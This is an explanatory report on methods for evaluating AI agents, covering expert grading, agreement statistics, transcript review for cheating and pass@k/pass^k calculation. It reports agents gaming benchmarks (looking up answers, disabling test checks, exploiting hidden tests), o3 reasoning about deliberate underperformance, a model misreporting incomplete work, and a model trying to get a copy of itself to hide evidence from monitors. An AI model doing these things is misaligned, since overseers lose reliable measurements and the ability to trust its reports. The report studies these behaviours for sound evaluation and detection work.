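For some work, very few people are qualified to judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed. For each question, the agent got six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

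The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the second paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". A rubric could include the criterion "the conclusions follow from the evidence", but a grader needs to know the field to see how many other signals the agent could have tried. (Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a program could have caught.)

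The agents had also asked AI reviewers for feedback, and the reviewers raised many of the same objections. But they listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The human experts were better at judging which flaws were fatal. We can't tell from this whether the AI reviewers recognise good research, because neither paper was good.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions their own way, so they may have been biased against a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They argue that the papers were bad enough that any bias would not matter, and they published the expert reviews so that others can check. The detailed faults, such as drawing a general conclusion from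 a few failed signals, support the rejections better than the scores alone. But two papers are too few to estimate how often agents could produce acceptable research.

### How much experts disagree

On GDPval, agreement between two experts who graded the same work was 71%. Each expert preferred the model's work, preferred the professional's or called a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues count two matching verdicts as full agreement, a tie and a preference as half agreement, and opposite preferences as no agreement. Experts who chose a winner by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is well above chance but far from a consensus.

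The evaluators of the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, which seems much better. But Mazeika and colleagues measured this when even the best agent failed 97.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree:

0.03² + 0.97² = 94.2%

The high figure therefore mostly reflects how much of the work was obviously bad, which is the same problem kappa is meant to correct. It is weak evidence of whether evaluators agree on which projects to accept. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex.

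In two experiments, the NeurIPS conference had separate committees review the same human-written papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviews would have rejected roughly half of the papers accepted in the first. The two figures are compatible. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, each rejects about 12 or 13 of the papers the other accepted. An evaluator should therefore report how often a second expert confirms an acceptance, as well as how often the experts agree overall.

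Reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them missed something. If one finds a broken formula in a spreadsheet, the other will probably change their mind. Other disagreements come from different standards or tastes, and more careful reading won't remove them. In METR's 2025 study, one code change skipped missing entries in a list, while the human version didn't. The tests didn't cover this case, and the reviewer wasn't sure which behaviour was right.

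### Slow reviews and hidden errors

Expert grading is slow. Each GDPval comparison took over an hour on average, so the 1,980 comparisons needed to grade one model (nine for each of 220 tasks) would take about 2,000 hours, although experts save time when they rank several models' work together. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost an estimated $86, about a quarter of what it costs to have a professional do the task.

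Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index had up to 20 minutes to judge each project and took 11.4 minutes on average. At that rate, three evaluators would need about 137 hours of combined time to each grade all 240 of an agent's projects. Twenty minutes is enough to notice a corrupt file or an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes, but it may not be enough to find a subtle error in days of engineering work.

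An attractive result can make such an error easier to miss. One Remote Labor Index project asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image, but it had used an image generator to make it, and its 3D model was malformed. A reviewer has to open the model to discover this. Evaluators can reduce the risk by listing the files reviewers must inspect and asking them to check a few calculations or sources before giving an overall verdict.

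Reviewers may also become less careful or more lenient as they tire, but there is little direct evidence of this from agent evaluations. METR's maintainers worked in waves, and later waves repeated the same tasks with different models' solutions. The acceptance rate rose by an estimated 1.6 percentage points per wave, which METR interprets as no evidence of an effect. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 9, so METR could easily have missed a real drift. Comparing waves also doesn't measure whether maintainers get worse during a long day. With little effort, evaluators can randomise the order, so that no agent's work always comes last, and slip in some earlier work again to check whether reviewers give the same verdict.

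### Blinding, second reviewers and adjudication

Blinding is meant to prevent reviewers from favouring a particular company's model or marking down anything made by AI. Evaluators remove names from the files and mix the agents' work with human work. But style can still reveal the author. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues left these clues in because editing the text would have changed the work they were testing. Evaluators can at least ask reviewers to guess who made each piece after grading it, and check whether the guesses are related to the verdicts.

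At least two experts should grade each piece independently and write down their reasons before they see each other's verdicts. Otherwise the second may follow the first, and their agreement won't show how reliable they are. Evaluators should keep the original verdicts even if the experts later change their minds.

If the experts disagree, another expert can adjudicate by reading their reasons and inspecting the work. A majority vote is simpler but can discard the best evidence. Suppose two reviewers accept the bathroom design because the image looks good, and a third rejects it because the 3D model is malformed. The design would pass a majority vote, but an adjudicator could open the model and confirm the fault.

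Adjudicating disagreements doesn't catch errors that both experts miss, so someone should also check a sample of the cases on which they agreed. On a hard benchmark, where false passes distort the result most, it makes sense to check all the accepted work. Mazeika and colleagues audited every project marked as successful for this reason.

### The limit on testing automatic graders

Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to compare work in the way their experts do. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. As a simple calculation shows, these figures do not establish that the model is almost as good as an expert, or that 71% is the highest agreement any grader could reach.

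Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and no ties, and that each expert finds it with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 71% gives a ≈ 0.82. A perfect grader would then agree with a single expert 82% of the time, since it would differ whenever the expert was wrong. Under the same assumptions, a grader with 66% agreement is right about 75% of the time. The five-point difference in agreement therefore corresponds to about seven points in accuracy.

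Comparing the grader with the majority of three experts raises the limit to just over 91%. More experts would raise it further, but only if their errors are independent. If attractive formatting sways most of the experts, the majority will be wrong too, and a grader that has the same bias will look more accurate than one that doesn't. Where experts disagree because their tastes differ, there may be no right answer. It is then better to report how their verdicts were divided than to treat the majority as correct.

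A grader that matches experts on one set of agents may also fail on the next. The Center for AI Safety built a judge agent for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted its strictness so that it passed about as much of four older agents' work as people had. It then graded two newer models:

| Work by | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older agents, used for calibration | 3.3% | about 3% |
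| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge must have passed at least 12% of GPT-5.5's unacceptable work, while its false pass rate on the older agents can't have been much above 3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking relative progress. The Center for AI Safety attributes the errors to the judge's difficulty operating professional software, which it would have to use to discover flaws like the fake bathroom image. Evaluators who rely on such a judge therefore need a new sample of expert verdicts for each generation of agents.

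## Reading transcripts for failures the score misses

An expert reviewing a finished report can tell whether its figures are right, but usually not whether the agent calculated them or found them in somebody else's report. Pass/fail checks on the outcome have the same limitation, so evaluators also read transcripts to find passes the agent didn't deserve and failures that had little to do with the agent.

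### Good outcomes from bad trials

Some trials reach the right result by breaking a rule, for example when a τ-bench agent processes a return without the customer's confirmation. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project led from Princeton University, included a search for such cases. The researchers ran 21,730 trials of nine models on nine benchmarks, then had GPT-5 read 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks and flag particular kinds of behaviour.

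In AssistantBench, one of the four, agents research practical questions on the web and are not allowed to guess. An agent might correctly name the closest bar with wheelchair access without checking any source about access. GPT-5 flagged this kind of missing check in 67.0% of failed trials and 44.7% of successful ones, so many of the successes rested partly on guesses.

An agent can also look up an answer instead of working it out. In eight AssistantBench trials, an agent found the expected answer in a copy of the benchmark's data on Hugging Face or in a research paper. Not all of these agents cheated. In one trial, GPT-4.1 found an answer but continued its research without using it. A program that only checked for visits to pages containing the answers would have flagged that trial too.

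Other agents exploit a weakness in the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old transcripts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. They count it as cheating when an agent uses a gap between what a task should measure and how it was built, so that its success no longer measures the skill. They give these figures as lower bounds:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of trials solved this way |
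|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended security hole | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are tiny, but they can matter more when comparing models. CAISI traced three of the Cybench cases to GPT-5 and one to o3, and found none among the other models it had tested.

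An outcome check also misses damage outside the part of the environment it inspects, such as when an agent deletes an unrelated file. OpenAI reports that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to take or attempt actions the user didn't ask for, although the rates are low.

Agents also sometimes misreport their own work. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked for an estimate based on ten years of snowfall data, it found data for only some of those years but presented the result as complete. If such an estimate is close to the correct answer, graders can only catch the problem by reading the transcript.

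*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that how an agent reaches a correct answer matters, because a benchmark is supposed to predict how the agent will do elsewhere. This is convincing when the agent finds the answer key, since a real customer's question doesn't have one. But an unexpected method that would also work for the customer is a genuine success, so a reviewer has to judge whether the agent's method would work outside the benchmark.

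Transcripts also show which failures would be most harmful. A web benchmark gives a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card number. On τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, the chance that all five trials of a task pass, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant the forbidden request. An airline would care about that difference because customers soon learn that asking again works.

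### Failures caused by the test

A low score may be the fault of a crashing browser, a missing file or a software package that the agent can't install. In the Princeton study, GPT-5 flagged barriers of this kind in roughly 40% or more of the failed trials on three benchmarks. It also flagged the agents' own mistakes in using their tools:

| Benchmark | Barrier, failed trials | Barrier, successful trials | Tool mistake, failed trials | Tool mistake, successful trials |
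|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56.4% | 2.3% | 32.1% | 24.5% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 43.8% | 28.0% | 97.7% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench | 40.3% | 10.6% | 89.7% | 83.9% |

Interpreting the flags requires comparing failed trials with successful ones. On SciCode, nearly every trial included a tool mistake, so these mistakes can't explain why some trials failed. Barriers are a more plausible explanation, at least on CORE-Bench, where they were almost four times as common in failed trials as in successful ones. The gap was even larger on AssistantBench, but it is much weaker evidence because the rubric there counts a barrier only when a trial ends without an answer, and such a trial is very unlikely to succeed.

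Even on CORE-Bench, removing the barriers might not turn many failures into passes, because an agent that gets past a missing package may still make a mistake later. To find out, evaluators would have to restore the trial to the moment before the failure, correct the problem and let the agent continue. The Princeton researchers lacked the resources to do this. An easier test is to repair the environment and rerun the whole benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues cite researchers who improved performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing packages.

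Refusals also lower scores. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that some models declined a cybersecurity task outright and others stopped working on it without saying so. A pass rate counts both as failures, so it understates what a model could do for someone who gets around its refusals.

### A review from start to finish

Suppose a travel company runs its booking agent four times on each of 100 tasks, producing 400 transcripts, more than anyone wants to read closely. The reviewers read a random sample to estimate how common each failure is. They also read every result that looks suspicious, such as a failure on an easy task, a pass on a task that stronger agents fail, or a pass that took far fewer steps than usual.

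*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests other places to look, including tasks where the agent's results vary a lot and trials that scored close to the pass threshold or nearly ran out of steps. It recommends reading some transcripts in full, though reviewers can cover more by reading only the beginning and end of others.

For each transcript, a reviewer who knows the business writes down the first thing that went wrong. *AI Evals*, a guide based on a course for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends this because early errors cause later ones. If the agent searches for flights on 12 June instead of 21 June, the fare, seat and confirmation email will also be wrong. A reviewer who noted all four errors would count one mistake four times.

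These notes should be free text, because reviewers who start with a detailed checklist tend to overlook whatever isn't on it. They should also include problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a booking system that can't issue receipts. The reviewers can look for causes after they have decided which problems matter.

Next, the reviewers group similar notes into categories, such as "wrong date", "paid before the customer agreed" and "search tool timed out", and count them. The surprising passes and easy failures help identify categories but should be left out of the counts, since the reviewers chose them for being unusual. The guide recommends reading at least 30 transcripts without a model's suggestions, which could bias the reviewer, and then continuing with a model's help. About 100 transcripts in total is a reasonable minimum, and reviewers stop when new ones no longer add or change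 a category.

Some categories of failure need only a repair, such as correcting a wrong setting that made the search tool time out. The others can become new checks. A program can compare the date in the agent's search with the date the customer gave, but deciding whether the customer agreed to a payment probably requires a model judge.

Simple text searches of transcripts often miss failures. Dubois and colleagues suspected that refusals were lowering scores on a set of cybersecurity tasks, so they searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed others, because models word them in many ways. They replaced the search with a model judge that sorts each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, hesitation followed by real progress, avoidance without an explicit refusal, and persistent refusal.

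Finally, the reviewers test each check on transcripts they didn't use to write it. For a model judge, *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples per type of failure, with 40–45% set aside for one final test. Ideally, that test includes 30 to 50 good examples and the same number of bad ones. This is enough to identify a poor judge but not to confirm that a judge is excellent, since one that catches all 30 bad examples could still be missing nearly 10% of such failures.

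### A second look at τ-bench

Kirgis and colleagues reviewed τ-bench's 50 airline tasks this way, using trials by 13 models. They began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and those on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read transcripts alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and judged whether each failed agent deserved to fail. The researchers checked every task by hand.

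Kirgis and colleagues found 25 flawed tasks. Nine had an answer key that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Cuadron and colleagues had already flagged 24 tasks, but Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing, so each review is a useful check on the other. They agree on 41 of the 50 tasks, including 20 that both consider flawed. The kappa is 0.64, which is decent agreement for questions like whether an instruction is ambiguous.

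Without the 25 flawed tasks, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by almost half. But if agents never passed a flawed task five times out of five, dropping half the tasks would by itself double the average to 41.6%. The result therefore shows that agents almost never passed the flawed tasks consistently, but not that they would pass corrected versions. The search also started from tasks that agents fail, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not they are flawed. Still, the manual checks and the overlap with the earlier list make it likely that most of the flaws are real.

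### Letting a model read first

The transcripts in the Princeton study contain 2.5 billion tokens, far more than people could read. Using a model to help read them, the researchers also found a serious error in their own study. Their agent scaffold, which came from τ-bench's official code, gives the model being tested a few worked examples before it starts, and some of these examples were tasks from the test. The researchers discarded all the results, after spending about $1,000 on the evaluations.

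CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a typical design. Three models each receive the transcript, the original score, the known solution and a rubric of cheating methods, with examples of what does and doesn't count. For each suspected case, they give a justification, a confidence from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5. A model that knows the intended solution can more easily recognise an unintended one, so NIST encourages benchmark developers to supply machine-readable solutions. It also warns them to limit access, because an agent could find a published solution online.

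A person has to check the flags, and the message numbers make this quick. Dubois and colleagues report that model readers sometimes claim to find things that plainly aren't in the transcript, so they recommend asking for an explanation and a citation with every flag.

People checked three of the Princeton study's rubrics and agreed with 87% of 49 flags on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 on τ-bench and all 31 on CORE-Bench. These figures measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. Even 31 out of 31 is compatible with a true precision of 91%. The study doesn't report recall, the share of real cases that the model flags, because people would have had to read many long, unflagged transcripts.

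Kirgis and colleagues could measure both on the airline tasks, because they had checked all 50. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 flawed tasks, but also 12 of the 25 sound ones. Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 flawed tasks and nine sound ones. Cuadron and colleagues had also flagged four of those nine, so some of the apparent false alarms may be real flaws. This accuracy is good enough for a first pass when a person makes the final decision. But if the researchers had deleted every task GPT-5 flagged, they would have lost almost half of the sound ones.

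One objection is that a model that reads transcripts needs testing just as the original grader did, and so does whatever tests it, without end. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a finished record is much easier than doing the task. That seems right for a visit to a forbidden website, but less clearly so for a subtle error in a physics calculation, which a reader may be no better at noticing than the agent was.

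### Rare failures and random samples

Suppose reviewers read 50 random transcripts and find no violations. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁵⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

So the agent could still be breaking a rule in about 5.8% of its bookings. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of transcripts gives nearly the same upper limit, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean transcripts.

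A random sample of 50 transcripts would have had a 91% chance of including at least one case of cheating on CVE-Bench, where the rate was 4.8%, but only a 14% chance on Cybench, where the rate was 0.3%. Reading until no new categories appear can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in 1% of trials has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 random transcripts.

The true uncertainty is often larger, because trials of the same task resemble each other. For example, if only one task in the benchmark has an answer online, reading 50 transcripts from other tasks can't reveal the problem.

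Reviewers therefore have to search for rare failures. To find agents that looked up answers, they can start with the trials in which the agent used the internet. A program can easily pick out nearly all of these, and reviewers can then read them or give them to a model judge. If agents used the internet in 30 of 1,000 trials and reviewers confirm six violations, the rate is at least 0.6%, and it could be higher if the filter missed some. Dubois and colleagues recommend also reviewing a sample of the transcripts the search did not flag, although the arithmetic above applies to that sample too. If reviewers read 50 of the other 970 trials and find no violations, there could still be more than 50 among the rest.

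### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. This decision changed the result more than twentyfold in METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June.

METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent harness. In some trials, the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it found hidden code that gave away the expected answer.

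| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

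Each rule has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the trial as a failure can make the model look too weak. Counting it as a success gives credit for a skill the model didn't demonstrate. Discarding the trial left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is enormous. If METR missed some cheating, those trials count as successes under all three rules, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

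METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR states that it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

More trials under the same conditions wouldn't solve this problem. It would be better to close the loopholes, state the rules clearly in the instructions, as Hamin and Edelman advise, and rerun the affected tasks. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so evaluators should publish the wording along with the score.

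### Reasoning that isn't in the transcript

A transcript contains only what the software recorded. If an agent runs a script that overwrites a file, the transcript will include the command but may not include the change. Reviewers looking for side effects therefore also need to compare the environment before and after the trial. They need the instructions the agent received too, which may come from a combination of the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's developer. Without those instructions, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent broke a rule or never received it.

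The model's reasoning is harder to obtain. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, which ordinary customers don't get. Seeing a model's reasoning can greatly change how a reviewer interprets a failure. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high score in physics might count against it, so it should answer incorrectly on purpose. Without that passage, its wrong answers would have looked like ignorance.

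A model can also act on considerations that it never writes down. A transcript with no sign of deception could come from an honest model or from one that keeps its intentions out of the text, and even a careful reader can't tell which.

METR found the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI can detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect something worse. METR credits this partly to OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions. METR might be more worried by a future model that shows far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because that model may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI has already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says that ruling out such evasion would require deep access to the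 developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't normally have when they test a model before release.

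## How pass@k and pass^k are calculated

Once a grader has marked every trial as a pass or a fail, evaluators estimate both pass@k and pass^k from each task's number of trials, n, and number of passes, c. Some common mistakes in this calculation change a score by tens of percentage points.

### One success or an unbroken run

The idea behind pass@k comes from research on code generation. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that turned line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++. It could compile a candidate program, run it on example tests, and try another if that one failed. They measured its "success rate at B", the share of problems solved within a budget of B trials. Its first candidates solved about 25% of the problems, and a budget of 100 trials raised this to 44.7%.

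Those trials weren't independent, because the system began with the most likely candidates and used the compiler's error messages to choose the next ones. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used a simpler setup in which a model writes k programs for the same problem, each from scratch, and solves the problem if any of them passes the tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100.

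Much of the benefit of extra tries disappears without tests to pick out the working program. With 100 tries at each problem, a version of Codex with further training wrote at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems. But when Chen and colleagues instead picked the program the model had given the highest average probability per token, only 44.5% of the picks worked.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024 because a customer service agent can't pick its best attempt. At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the average pass rate.

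### Counting groups of trials

The simplest way to measure pass@5 is to run five trials of every task and count the tasks with at least one pass. This is valid but noisy, because each task contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues reduced this noise by generating 200 programs per problem and considering every possible group of k programs from the 200.

For example, the rebooking agent from the beginning of this report passed three of its four trials. If the passes are A, B and C and the failure is D, there are six ways to choose two trials (AB, AC, BC, AD, BD and CD). All six pairs contain at least one pass, so the estimate of pass@2 is 6/6 = 100%. Only three pairs (AB, AC and BC) contain two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/6 = 50%.

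The general formulas do the same counting. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of the C(n, k) possible groups of trials, C(n − c, k) consist entirely of failures and C(c, k) entirely of passes. So for one task:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a task has fewer than k failures, C(n − c, k) is 0 and pass@k is 100%. If it has fewer than k passes, pass^k is 0%. For each metric, the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

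You can think of pass^k as the chance that k trials, drawn at random without replacement, all pass. The chance that the first trial passes is c/n. If it does, c − 1 passes remain among n − 1 trials, so the chance that the second passes is (c − 1)/(n − 1), and so on for k draws. Multiplying these fractions gives the same answer as the formula, and is a better way to compute it because it avoids very large numbers such as C(200, 100), which has 59 digits. Chen and colleagues' published code for pass@k also multiplies small terms together.

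Evaluators need at least k trials per task to use these formulas. With exactly k trials, as when APEX-Accounting computes pass^8 from eight attempts, there is only one possible group of k, so each task contributes either 0 or 1.

### Eight passes in ten trials

Suppose an agent passes eight of ten trials of one task, and an evaluator wants pass^8. The formula gives:

C(8, 8) / C(10, 8) = 1/45 = 2.2%

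A simpler method is to take the observed pass rate and raise it to the eighth power:

(8/10)⁸ = 16.8%

The two answers are far apart because the simple method samples trials with replacement, so it can count the same pass several times. The formula counts only selections of eight different passes, and there are only eight passes among the trials.

The formula has the advantage of being unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole ten-trial experiment would equal the true value. The following table shows this for an agent whose true success rate on the task is 80%, so that its true pass^8 is 16.8%:

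| Passes out of 10 | How often this happens | Formula | Simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | 1.7% or less |
| Average | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The simple method is right when the agent passes exactly eight of the ten trials, but on average it is 12 points too high, because taking the eighth power makes high results raise the estimate more than low results reduce it. Ten passes out of ten raise the estimate from 16.8% to 100%, while six out of ten lower it by only about 15 points. For pass@k, the same shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives values that are too low on average.

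Although the formula is right on average, its estimate from a single experiment can be far off. The estimates in the table have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, almost twice the true value of 16.8%. A single experiment will usually give the agent a score of 0% or 2.2%, occasionally 100%, and never 16.8%.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions. For eight passes in ten trials, the commonly used Wilson interval gives a success rate between 49% and 94%. Raising both ends to the eighth power gives a pass^8 between 0.3% and 63%. We therefore learn very little about this task's pass^8 from ten trials, whichever formula we use.

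Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, a system for testing agents with simulated users of different personalities, use the same example and draw too strong a conclusion. They take the 2.2% to be the chance that eight users in a row would all have a good experience. It is actually the chance that eight trials drawn from these particular ten all passed. If the agent really succeeds 80% of the time, eight users in a row will be served well 16.8% of the time. And if we had no idea of the success rate before the test and considered all values equally plausible, then after eight passes in ten trials, the chance that the next eight trials all pass is 17%. (All of this assumes that the eight users want the same thing. Pass^k repeats one task, while real customers bring different ones.)

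More trials make estimates of pass^k more reliable, but even 16 can be too few. Agarwal and colleagues also ran 16 trials of a customer service agent based on GPT-5.2 for each combination of task and personality. On a task about refund eligibility, the agent passed 14 or 15 times, depending on the personality. Its pass rate was therefore 88% or 94%, and its pass^8 was 23% or 50%. Because one more failure cuts the pass^8 estimate by more than half, this difference would be weak evidence that the agent copes better with one personality than another.

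The formula is much more accurate when evaluators average it over many tasks. With 100 tasks like the one in the table, random errors largely cancel and the standard deviation falls from 30 points to 3. The simple method's random errors would shrink too, but its bias wouldn't, so it would give about 29%, with a small margin of error, when the true value is 17%. That bias is the main reason to use the formula instead, and the 30-point standard deviation is the reason to be wary of pass^k for any single task.

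### Unit tests are not trials

Both formulas assume that the n results are independent attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that breaks this assumption, in which the evaluator runs a coding agent once, then sets n to the number of unit tests and c to the number that the agent's program passes.

Suppose the program passes four of ten tests. Putting these numbers into the formula for pass@5 gives:

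1 − C(6, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 6/252 = 97.6%

If the task had five tests and the program passed two, the result would be 100%, because any group of five tests would include at least one pass. The program doesn't work in either case. The 97.6% is the chance that five tests picked at random include at least one the program passes. That figure isn't useful, and it also depends on how many tests the author wrote.

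In artificial data that Jiang and colleagues generated for three imaginary agents, this mistake produced pass@5 scores of 96–98%, while the correct calculation, using eight separate runs per task, gave 0–12%. This shows how large the error can be, though not how many published benchmarks make it. (They call the corrected measure "reliability@k". In spite of the name, it is ordinary pass@k and requires only one success in k trials.)

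They also ran Claude Code once on each of five real tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On average, its changes passed 80% of the hidden tests for a task, but it fully solved only one of the five tasks. A reader can often detect the mistake from the method description. If an agent attempted each task only once, the evaluator can report only pass@1.

### Why averaging comes last

An evaluator has to calculate pass@k or pass^k for each task separately and then average the results. Applying the formula to the overall pass rate instead measures something different.

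Chen and colleagues print three problems on which Codex succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With k = 10, the two orders of calculation give:

| | Chance per trial | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 90% | 100% | 34.9% |
| Medium problem | 17% | 84.5% | 0.0% |
| Hard problem | 0.5% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Average of the three (correct) | 35.8% | 63.1% | 11.6% |
| Calculated from the average of 35.8% | | 98.8% | 0.003% |

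Averaging the success rates before applying the formulas makes pass@k too high and pass^k too low whenever problems differ in difficulty, because it treats them all as equally hard. Codex would almost certainly solve a problem of average difficulty at least once in ten attempts, but it usually fails all ten attempts at the hard problem. It would almost never solve an average problem ten times in a row, but it does so with the easy one about a third of the time.

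Tasks always differ in difficulty, and the effect on pass^k is large in real benchmarks. In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass rate of about 61% on τ-bench's retail tasks. If every task had been equally difficult for it, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸ = 1.9%, but Yao and colleagues measured about 25%. An agent that always passed a quarter of the tasks and passed each of the others 48% of the time would get the same two scores. GPT-4o's actual success rates no doubt varied more than that. When Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo at least 40 times on every retail task, its success rates were spread across the whole range from near zero to near 100%.

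As k grows, pass^k falls quickly at first, because the agent becomes more likely to fail at least one attempt at the tasks it sometimes fails. Pass^k then levels off near the share of tasks the agent practically never fails. Pass@k rises towards the share of tasks the agent can solve at all.

GPT-4o's 25% was striking at the time because a company that looked only at the 61% might have thought the agent was nearly ready for customers. Current agents do much better, and the best one in Princeton University's results scored 83.1% on the sound airline tasks. But a pass^8 from τ³-bench can't be compared with the 25% to measure progress, because τ³-bench uses corrected tasks.

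The 25% has a margin of error too. The usual method treats each task's estimate as one observation and divides the standard deviation of these estimates by the square root of the number of tasks. This gives the standard error, and the score plus or minus about two standard errors is a 95% confidence interval. With 115 retail tasks and a pass^8 of 25%, the standard error is at most about 4 percentage points, so the interval is at worst roughly 17% to 33%, well above 1.9%.

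### Ten runs of one benchmark

Most published scores come from a single run, with one trial per task. The best evidence of how much such a score depends on luck comes from Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH, a university in Stockholm, who ran 60,000 trials on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, but it would probably have been wider with more than ten runs, so the standard deviation is more useful. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, typically 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5, two runs of the same agent will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, and by more than 4 points about 5% of the time. So if a new version of an agent scores 33% and the old one scored 31%, based on one run each, that is very weak evidence of an improvement.

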